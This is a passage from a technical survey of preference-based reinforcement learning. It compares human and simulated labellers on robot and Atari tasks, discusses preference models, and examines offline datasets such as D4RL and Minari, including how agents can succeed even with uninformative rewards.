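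The comparison looks less even when measured in information, because a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, whereas a rating on a four-point scale can convey two. Ratings also imply an order between clips in different classes. If 1,000 clips are split equally among four classes, their ratings order 375,000 pairs, though these orderings are far from independent. They are all correct only if the labeller uses the scale consistently. The simulated teacher does, because it rates each clip by the range its built-in return falls in. Kharyal and colleagues also start with finer classes for poor behaviour and merge them as the agent improves, to imitate how people adjust their standards. But the simulated teacher sets these boundaries using each clip's exact return, which a person wouldn't know.

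For vision-language models, the number of calls may be a better measure of cost. With four pairs per round of training, a method that uses one call per pair makes four calls, and RL-VLM-F makes eight. Katkuri and colleagues also tried a version that makes only one call, for a single ranking. The count should include queries the model declines to answer. If it declines 400 of 1,000 queries, a paper that reports only "600 labels" leaves out two-fifths of the queries.

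A label budget usually excludes the labels used to choose an algorithm's settings. *B-Pref* tunes every algorithm separately for each environment. If a researcher tries 20 combinations of settings with 1,000 labels each, then uses another 1,000 for the final run, the budget is 1,000 labels but the experiment uses 21,000. An oracle can provide the extra 20,000 without human work, but a person labeling 900 an hour would need about 22 hours.

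## What changes when people give the labels

Most robotics research on human preferences still uses an oracle because hiring people is expensive, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). The studies that used people found that human choices differ from an oracle's in ways that adding random mistakes to the oracle doesn't reproduce. Some of these differences make the agent worse at the built-in task, and a few make it better.

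### What the contractors did

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and described each task to them in a sentence or two. Some of the descriptions set priorities that the built-in rewards don't share:

| Robot | What contractors looked for | How the built-in reward differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Movement to the right; if roughly tied, the height of the robot's centre | Pays for speed and for staying healthy, with nothing extra for height |
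| Ant | Standing upright; if tied, speed to the right | Adds speed and a posture bonus, so speed can make up for a lost bonus |
| Reacher, an arm that points at a target | Closeness to the target, with a steady middling distance better than near for a while and far for a while | Depends only on the total distance over the clip |

Suppose one Reacher arm spends half of a clip 2 centimetres from the target and the other half 10 centimetres away, while another arm stays 6 centimetres away throughout. Both clips earn the same total built-in reward, so the oracle's label is a tie, but a contractor who follows the instructions picks the arm that stayed at 6 centimetres.

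For Atari, the contractors played the game for five minutes before comparing clips. They chose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only the events they saw and ignoring how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing a block's colour was good, and jumping off the side or running into an enemy was very bad. Contractors treated a clip that began after the agent had died as average play, but one that showed the death as "definitely bad".

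The average answer took three to five seconds. At that pace, the 700 labels for a robot took between 35 minutes and an hour, and the 5,500 for an Atari game took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would save little. Their estimate covers only labelling time, not recruitment or supervision. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so the labels followed the planned schedule only roughly.

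### Tasks where people taught better than the oracle

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human labels nearly matched agents trained on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, except on Ant, where they were significantly better. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to prioritize standing upright, which guided the robot more usefully than the similar bonus in the built-in reward.

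On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, often matching the results from 40 percent fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall came from labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the agent's experience. On Q*bert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips under two seconds are confusing in that game.

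In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on contractors' labels beat the one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes a car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

This advantage probably depends on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN agents with the 2017 agents, which used A2C. These are the scores with simulated labels and no demonstrations:

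| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

DQN learned Enduro from an oracle without human encouragement, and in the 2018 experiments agents trained on human labels no longer did better at the game than agents trained on oracle labels. On BeamRider, Breakout and Q*bert, switching algorithms changed the score by a factor of two to five, more than most of the reported differences between human and oracle labels. Comparing labellers therefore means little unless both groups of agents use the same algorithm.

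### Ball contact in Pong, death in Montezuma's Revenge

The contractors in the 2018 study had no experience of reinforcement learning. They gave 6,800 or 3,400 labels per game, and the agents also learned from an expert's demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Agents trained on the contractors' labels beat those trained on the oracle's labels in only one of the nine games, BeamRider. They did about as well in most of the others and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

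The comparison slightly favours the oracle, which labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training. People labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps in that time. The agents with human labels therefore trained for longer on outdated reward models.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game score over stretches of play to see what the contractors had taught. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors had prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball, because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which do not lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

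The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This might have helped on games where points are hard to find, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because the model rewards it. In Q*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a 25-step clip. These errors mattered little because the model's predictions matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

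### Mistakes and different goals

When an agent trained on human labels scores badly, the contractors may have made mistakes or wanted something other than points. Ibarz and colleagues also list two causes unrelated to people: the reward model may fit its labels poorly, or the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward. Poor fitting is an unlikely explanation, because reward models trained on an oracle's labels mostly tracked the score well.

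To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers trained agents with an oracle that gave wrong labels at a fixed rate. At the 5 to 10 percent error rate they had observed in people, agents' performance hardly fell in most games but fell a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure on Montezuma's Revenge, but probably little of the failure on Pong and Breakout, where the preference for ball contact is the likelier cause.

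Even if the contractors preferred ball contact, they may not have cared more about hits than points. Suppose the paddle returns the ball without breaking a block in one Breakout clip, while in another the ball breaks a block and then falls off the screen. The second clip scores higher, but somebody who wants a high final score could reasonably choose the first, because the ball is still in play. The reward model is built on the assumption that people add up the rewards within a clip, so this choice trains it to reward the hit itself. Punishing death in Montezuma's Revenge makes sense in the same way, since a dead player can't score any more points.

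The contractors' encouragement on Enduro may come from the same habit of judging a moment by what it leads to. Such encouragement helps when the agent is unlikely to collect the intermediate reward without going on to reach the goal. Closing in on a car usually leads to overtaking it, but in Breakout an agent can collect easy hits by repeatedly dropping the ball.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the researchers' instructions. The 2017 instructions for Breakout mention hitting the ball before breaking blocks, and they call a visible death definitely bad. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the visible outcome, as the 2017 instructions had. If they also reused the other 2017 rules, some of the disagreement came from contractors following instructions.

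*Residual Reward Models* reports a clearer case of people wanting something other than what the built-in reward measures. Five volunteers gave 400 labels on Meta-World's Window-open task, in which a robot arm opens a window. The screen showed each clip's total built-in reward as a guide for close calls, so they could not have misjudged it. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the arm in the other clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. Five volunteers are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

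### Fifty people for every pair

Asking many people about the same pair makes it easier to distinguish slips from shared preferences. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge every pair on the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker stand, walk and run tasks. They used the majority answer as the label and dropped pairs where the majority answered "cannot tell".

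For each task, the agent first explored without a reward for 10,000 steps. It then received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, and trained until step 500,000. Metcalf and colleagues sent 200 pairs to the crowd in each round to be sure of 100 usable ones, and trained ten agents on different random selections. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. At the 2017 contractors' pace, that many answers would take between 230 and 390 hours, which helps explain why nobody routinely collects labels this way.

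The score is a normalized return, averaged over a period of training:

$$\text{normalized return}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{built-in reward of the agent trained on labels}}{\text{built-in reward of the agent trained on the built-in reward}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps in the period, and both agents are at the same point in training. A score of 1 means the labels were as good as the built-in reward.

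| Period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000, while labels arrived | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000, after the last labels | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the fairest comparison, because people and the oracle judged identical clips. People's labels gave better results on all three tasks, although their majority label matched the oracle's on only 71 percent of pairs for stand, 75 percent for walk and 58 percent for run. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain this. The early clips show a robot flailing on the ground, and people often called them equal, while the oracle always preferred one. This fits the *B-Pref* result that a simulated teacher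 can teach better than an oracle if it labels close pairs as ties. The high scores for run are less impressive than they look, because the agent trained on the built-in reward had probably learned little about running by then either.

The early advantage was brief, and the two groups were practically equal over the labelling period as a whole. After the last round of labels, the oracle's agents pulled ahead, most of all on the stand task, where the gap of 0.35 is far larger than the variation between runs.

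Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Their data make it doubtful that this is because people could not tell the clips apart. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Independent mistakes cannot explain much of the difficulty either. If each person errs 10 percent of the time, a majority vote of 50 people is almost never wrong, and at 30 percent it is wrong on less than one pair in a hundred.

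The gap was widest on the stand task, which also had the lowest overall match between people and the oracle. Yet by the later rounds, people mostly agreed with one another. This pattern would appear if people shared a standard that differs from the built-in reward, or if they all had the same perceptual limit, such as difficulty seeing small differences in height. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

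The gap between the agents opened when the labels stopped, so it may also have opened because people could no longer correct an agent that exploited errors in its reward model. Metcalf and colleagues think the models fitted to the crowd's labels generalized less well to behaviour the labels had not covered. More rounds of labels would show whether people could have closed the gap.

Choosing only the labels on which people agreed did not help reliably. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, or a random selection:

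| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement between people | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement between people | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

As Metcalf and colleagues conclude, these results support using an oracle for early development, but they come from only one learning method. For a benchmark, it matters more whether two methods rank in the same order with human labels as with oracle labels, and testing this would require training at least two methods on both kinds.

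A majority vote can also hide real differences between people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) took a method for choosing informative queries that had been developed with oracle labels and tested it on crowd labels. The method was designed for a single labeller. According to the paper, crowd labels may mix several distinct sets of preferences, which could be hard to capture with its algorithms.

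### Getting more from an hour of labelling

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface meant to speed up labelling by letting people compare groups of clips. It arranges the agent's clips in a circular chart with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches them, moves any misplaced clips and chooses the better group. If the groups have $m$ and $n$ clips, the program turns the answer into $\max(m,n)$ pairs, enough for each clip to appear at least once. Using all $m\times n$ pairs often left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

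Ten people who work with reinforcement learning taught the Hopper using both this interface and ordinary pairs, with the instructions from 2017 and 21 minutes of labelling for each:

| Measure | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Labels that contradict the built-in reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface produced the better agent in seven of the ten cases, but the difference in return was not statistically significant. Neither average return was high for Hopper, where an agent can earn about 1,000 by standing still, though the best agent in the study passed 2,500. Participants found the group interface more efficient but more mentally demanding.

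Kompatscher and colleagues call a label a mistake if it contradicts the built-in reward, but some of these labels may be correct under the instructions. For example, if two Hoppers move right at about the same speed, a labeller following the instructions would choose the one whose centre is higher, even if the other is slightly faster and so gets a higher built-in reward.

In tests with simulated users on six tasks, interactive grouping gave a 69 percent higher normalized return than ordinary pairs. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when both methods had the same number of labels, so much of the benefit seems to come from collecting more labels. The simulated user also chose groups by their true average returns, which a person can only estimate by watching.

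The variety of labelled pairs may matter as much as their number. Kompatscher and colleagues point out that if people label only obvious pairs, such as a standing robot and a fallen one, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forwards against lying still. This could explain why the pairs with the highest agreement were of so little use for training in the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues.

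*CRED* (2026) uses very few questions and chooses the pairs to compare, and their environments, to be as informative as possible. In a study where 25 people each answered six questions per task, the learned reward for a navigation task had a median correlation of 0.78 with the reference reward, against 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. Participants also reported less mental effort. However, in experiments by Metz and colleagues, a high correlation did not guarantee that the agent performed well.

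### Bringing people closer to the model

The reward model's assumption that people add up rewards is itself open to change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether training or a different question can make people's choices fit the formula that the algorithm uses. The experiments compare the usual sum of rewards, called partial return, with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

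$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the return from state $s_t$ if every decision from then on is the best one. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the return from taking action $a_t$ in that state and then making the best decisions. A clip in which every action is the best one has a regret of zero.

In the delivery task used for the experiments, a vehicle on a grid loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts 10 moves from the goal, so that the best possible return is 40. In one clip it makes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0. In another it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a partial return of −2. It can then gain at most 37 more, so its best possible total is 35 and its regret is 5. The second clip is therefore better by partial return but worse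 by regret.

An oracle compares segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. The people in these experiments tended to judge segments by regret, or how far the behaviour fell short of optimal, even when they weren't prompted to. This is consistent with the contractors' labels, which valued returning the ball for what it made possible later.

The experimenters first taught everyone the task's true reward, so that they could check which formula each person's choices followed. They then tried several ways to influence those choices:

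| Intervention | People per group | Effect when aiming for partial return | Effect when aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Strong shift | Strong shift |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Strong shift | Strong shift |
| Training on one task, labelling another | 10 | Strong shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | Slight shift, not significant |

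Showing people the numbers requires knowing the reward, so it serves only as a proof of concept. Changing the question takes the least effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the experimenters asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the task with random teleporting tunnels, none of the new questions shifted people significantly towards its intended formula, and one shifted them towards a different formula.

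When people's choices fit a formula better, the rewards learned from those choices were usually better too. The exception was people trained to calculate partial return. Their choices followed it closely, but the rewards learned from them often led to poor policies. According to the paper, this happens because partial returns don't determine a unique reward. The unknown constant per step is a likely cause, since it can give the vehicle a higher return for never arriving.

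Training also takes effort. People who learned to calculate regret on the delivery task and then learned a second task reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. This may be why the training did not carry over.

The groups were small and the tasks were simple grids, so how well a new question would work on a robot or an Atari game is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2017 when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which is close to asking for partial return. The 2018 contractors received the same advice but still rewarded ball contact and punished death.

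## Preference learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from stored behaviour produced by other agents, people or programs, and never acts during training. This suits fields such as healthcare and robotics, where records may be plentiful but an untrained agent's experiments could be dangerous. It also suits preference learning, because labellers can compare stored clips without anyone having to run a partly trained agent to make new ones.

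The main difficulty is that a dataset does not show what would have happened after actions that nobody took. An ordinary off-policy algorithm may overestimate the value of such an action, and because the agent cannot try it, no new data corrects the error. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, either giving low values to actions that lead away from the data or keeping the policy close to the one that produced the data. But an agent that stays close to good data may do well whatever its reward model predicts, which makes the reward model hard to evaluate.

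### D4RL and Minari

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released the standard collection of datasets, with simulators for testing the trained agents. For Gym's Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the datasets differ in the skill of the agent that produced them:

| Dataset | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|
| random | A policy with random weights |
| medium | A partly trained SAC agent |
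| medium-replay | Everything the SAC agent did on its way to the medium level |
| medium-expert | Equal amounts of medium and expert behaviour |
| expert | A nearly optimal agent |

Most of D4RL's locomotion datasets contain one or two million steps, though Hopper's medium-replay dataset has only about 200,000. Other D4RL tasks use data from human demonstrations or hand-written controllers. In Maze2D, the data comes from a planner steering a ball to one random goal after another, and the trained agent has to reach a fixed goal. It can do this by combining parts of different recorded journeys, which is called stitching. If one journey goes from A to B and another from B to C, the agent can learn to go from A to C.

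D4RL normalizes scores with the same formula as Atari's human-normalized score, but uses an expert instead of the human player and multiplies the result by 100, so random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

The original datasets depend on versions of Gym and MuJoCo's Python software that nobody maintains any more. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, present a successor format from the Farama Foundation, with 338 datasets and 55 million steps. Loading one takes a few lines:

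```python
import minari

pen_data = minari.load_dataset("D4RL/pen/expert-v2", download=True)
sample = pen_data.sample_episodes(n_episodes=20)
env = pen_data.recover_environment()
```

The last line rebuilds the environment that produced the data, including any wrappers. Minari also stores the random seeds and the required software versions, so another researcher can regenerate the data.

Each episode contains observations, actions, rewards, separate flags for termination and truncation, and sometimes `info`. The metadata includes each episode's total reward, which researchers often use to keep only the best tenth of episodes. In a preference-learning experiment, this filter would reveal the built-in reward, as the reward column would.

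Scores on the original D4RL datasets and Minari's reproductions are not interchangeable. According to the Farama Foundation's *D4RL*, the reproductions follow the same principles as the originals but are not all identical. Minari's datasets for the Gym robots are new, and their experts are stronger. On Walker2d, the Minari expert's return is 1.49 times that of the D4RL expert, so a score of 100 requires a higher return.

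### Label, fit, relabel, train

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe the offline version of learning from preferences:

```
cut the stored episodes into clips

repeat:
    find a pair of clips on which the reward models disagree
    ask the labeller which clip is better
    fit the reward models to all labels so far

for each stored step:
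    replace its reward with the predicted reward

run an offline algorithm on the relabelled dataset
```

Unlike in the online loop, the clips never show the agent's own behaviour, and the reward model is frozen before the policy starts to learn. On some Atari games, agents persistently exploited frozen reward models. Pessimism should reduce this danger because it keeps the agent near the data, and therefore near the behaviour that the labellers judged. A fixed set of clips also lets two methods train on exactly the same labels, whereas online agents each produce their own clips.

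Agents may need only a few preference labels. With at most 15 labels from an oracle, agents scored 93.5 in the small maze and 86.4 in the medium maze, on a scale where 100 is the result with the true reward. Choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five main tasks, but each result averages only three runs.

### When any reward will do

Shin and colleagues also tested whether D4RL's tasks need a reward model. They replaced every reward in a dataset with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The table gives the unnormalized returns.

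| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
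| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

On Hopper's medium dataset, a reward model that gave the same number for every step would beat the true reward. The last column measures how much performance drops without an informative reward:

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max(\text{true}-\text{best alternative},\,0)}{\text{true}-\text{worst alternative}}\times100\%$$

The alternatives are the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy. For the medium maze, this gives $(134.6-44.8)/(134.6-30.5)\approx86\%$.

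AWR's update shows why a zero reward can work. The algorithm raises the probability of each recorded action in proportion to a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours better actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1. AWR then imitates the actions in the data, which is enough if those actions are good.

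A constant reward can do better than copying when episodes vary in length, because the recorded lengths still carry information about performance. Suppose every step earns 0.01, and two actions are equally common in some state, one followed by 200 more steps and the other by 50. Their returns are 2 and 0.5, with an average of 1.25. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $e^{0.75}\approx2.1$ and $e^{-0.75}\approx0.47$, so the agent learns to favour the action that kept the robot upright longer.

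One weakness of this evidence is that AWR did badly even with the true reward. It earned only 572 on Hopper's expert dataset, where a strong agent gets about 3,500. An algorithm that makes poor use of the true reward could make rewards look less important than they are.

### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with stronger algorithms and more misleading rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using the true reward, zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or the negative of the true reward. The table gives normalized scores for one of the algorithms, ATAC, and for a policy that copies the data.

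| Dataset | Copying | True | Zero | Random | Reversed | True minus best wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | −9.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 | −2.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 10.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 18.5 |
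| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 8.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 45.1 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 0.9 |

On the Hopper medium dataset, agents penalized for moving forward and staying upright hopped better than agents rewarded for it. They also did far better than a policy trained to copy the data, so imitation alone cannot explain the result.

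The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, but only among policies that stay within the data in the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The reward hardly matters if the data are biased so that every policy that stays within them is good.

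In the Hopper medium dataset, a recording stops when the robot falls, and an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Leaning too far leads to states with no recorded continuation, and pessimism gives those states a low value. To stay among recorded states for long, the agent has to remain upright, and the recorded robots that did so were hopping forward. ATAC agents trained with a reward of zero stayed up for an average of 999.7 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for agents trained with the true reward.

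HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so the data have no bias towards longer episodes. On its medium dataset, agents trained with wrong rewards only matched the policy that copies the data. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain many kinds of behaviour, so an agent can behave well or badly while staying within the data, and it needs a reward to choose between the two. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a bad reward model.

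For the wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the step on which the robot falls, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. With the true reward, deleting these steps made little difference to ATAC on Hopper medium, where it scored 88.1 without them and 84.8 with them. But it cut the score of another algorithm, CQL, from 81.4 to 2.1 on Walker2d medium, also with the true reward. CQL's score of 2.0 with a zero reward therefore does not show that it needs the true reward.

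They also used each agent's true score in the simulator to choose its degree of pessimism from up to four settings. This gave the agents trained with wrong rewards a little information about the goal, but far too little to explain how they learned to hop.

### Which datasets pass the test

Anyone evaluating a reward model should also train agents on zero, constant and random rewards, with the same data, algorithm and amount of tuning. Shin and colleagues kept datasets on which replacing the true reward with these rewards reduced performance by about 20 percent or more. Five qualified: two mazes, traffic merging, HalfCheetah random and one kitchen task. The mazes are the most convincing, because the recorded ball visits random goals and only the reward identifies the goal that matters. HalfCheetah random is a poor choice because its return with the true reward is only 11, while the robot can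 reach more than 10,000. The kitchen scores are so coarse that the published table lists 0.3 for both the true and the zero reward.

The result also depends on the algorithm. Hopper medium-replay failed with AWR, but ATAC scored 24 points higher with the true reward than with any wrong one. HalfCheetah medium-expert failed with AWR at 11 percent, while about half of ATAC's score depended on the true reward. CQL scored 75.2 on the same dataset with the true reward and 81.2 with a zero reward. A dataset that passes in one paper may fail in another, so each paper needs its own baseline runs.

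Li and colleagues propose a measure of the bias in a dataset:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\big)}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper medium and 1.9 for Hopper medium-replay. The measure uses the worst of the wrong rewards, which suits the question of whether any reward would do. To judge a reward model, the best of them is a better comparison. On Hopper medium-replay the reversed reward scored only 48.1, but the random one scored 77.2 without any information about the task.

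A reward model's contribution is then the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

$$\frac{\text{learned}-\text{best uninformative}}{\text{true}-\text{best uninformative}}$$

Suppose an agent trained on labels scores 90 on Hopper medium-replay with ATAC. That is 89 percent of the 101.5 scored with the true reward, but the labels account for only $(90-77.2)/(101.5-77.2)\approx53$ percent of the gap between 77.2 and 101.5.

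Some later work has replaced the D4RL datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses new data from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, citing the high scores that agents reach on D4RL even when trained with wrong rewards. Episodes in these suites usually have a fixed length, which removes the bias towards longer recordings unless researchers change when episodes end. When Li and colleagues ended Meta-World episodes at success, agents trained with wrong rewards often did well there too. Fixed lengths don't prevent this when the data already come from an expert, as in D4RL's HalfCheetah expert dataset.

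Minari's new Hopper datasets may have the same weakness. Younis and colleagues report an average score of 95.4 for copying the data without using rewards, and scores between 94.5 and 96.1 for five methods that use rewards. A reward model has more room to help on the new maze datasets, where copying scores 58.3 and the best algorithm scores 85.9.

Another solution is to teach opposite goals from the same data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a modified CartPole in which every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing all the way round. From this one dataset, they trained agents to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it anticlockwise:

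| Goal | Steps showing the behaviour in the data | Steps after training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23 of 200 | 111 of 200 |
| Spin clockwise | 71 of 200 | 128 of 200 |
| Spin anticlockwise | 72 of 200 | 190 of 200 |

No single constant reward could produce all three behaviours, so the difference has to come from the labels.

### Datasets with human labels

In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 pairs of clips. In the medium maze, the best method scored 122.6 with these labels, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and at most 44.8 for the uninformative alternatives. The labels closed about 87 percent of the gap between the best uninformative alternative and the true reward. All six people also taught a ball to circle an open maze, although no recording contained a complete circuit.

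*Preference Transformer* (2023) uses real human preferences to test a different assumption about how people judge clips. The usual reward model scores each step separately and gives every step equal weight. Preference Transformer scores a clip as

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on what happened earlier in the clip and the weight $w_t$ can be larger for critical moments. A near-fall could then count for more than a second of ordinary walking. The method solved several control tasks on which earlier reward models failed. That comparison shows that the choice of reward model mattered, but not that the tasks needed one, since a misleading reward can do worse than a constant. On Hopper medium-replay, for instance, the reversed reward scored 29 points less than the random one.

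*Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides an annotation platform for several types of feedback, large crowdsourced datasets and ready-made offline algorithms. Because the human labels are shared, each research group doesn't have to pay to recruit its own crowd. However, the crowd's mistakes also remain in the data, because an agent trained offline never produces new clips in which labellers could notice and correct them.

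### From stored labels to new tasks

Recent work tries to learn more from each preference label. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) first learns to represent the stored behaviour without any reward, which reduces the number of labels needed afterwards. *OPRIDE* (2026) adapts exploration, which normally means trying new actions, to a fixed dataset.

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use stored labels from old tasks to train an agent online on a new one, without further human feedback. In the offline phase, they train a network to summarize each clip, a second network to represent the difference between two clips, and a reward model. Each task has its own input layers, so the robots can have different observations and actions.

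In the online phase, the agent acts in the new task and produces unlabelled pairs of clips. The method matches them with labelled pairs from the old tasks by optimal transport, a technique for finding correspondences between two sets of points. It then copies the labels to the new pairs, giving less weight to doubtful matches, and continues to train the reward model on them. By contrast, an earlier transfer method needed thousands of labels for each of about ten old tasks and hundreds or thousands more for the new one.

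On two robot-arm benchmarks and one walking benchmark, PrefO2O matched or beat methods trained on human labels for the new task. Wang and colleagues argue that people's preferences share a structure across related tasks. For example, people like efficient movements and stable grasps. Such preferences are more about how to do a task than what the task is. Labels from opening a drawer could teach an arm to approach the handle smoothly, but could also teach it to pull when the new task is to push. Because the agent learns the new task online, episode endings could also reveal part of the goal, so the constant-reward baseline is as useful here as it is offline.

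## Tasks designed for learning from people

Most common suites were built for ordinary reinforcement learning, so researchers who study human feedback have to hide what the tasks reveal about the goal. Other researchers have designed tasks specifically for learning from people, and some of these tasks have no reward function.

### Small tasks that test one thing

DERAIL, the set of tasks that includes EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, is based on an idea from software testing. Testing a single function can show where a program is broken, which a test of the whole program may not. Freire and colleagues designed each task to check one ability or one common fault, an aim they call isolation. They also aimed for parsimony, keeping tasks simple so that many algorithms can run on them quickly, and for coverage, so that an algorithm that passes all of them is likely to work elsewhere.

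RiskyPath checks whether an algorithm handles chance correctly. The agent starts in state 0 and should reach state 2, which pays 1 per step. The safe route goes through state 1. A shortcut leads straight to state 2 half the time, but otherwise to state 3, which pays −100 per step and has no exit. An episode lasts five steps:

| Route | State at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
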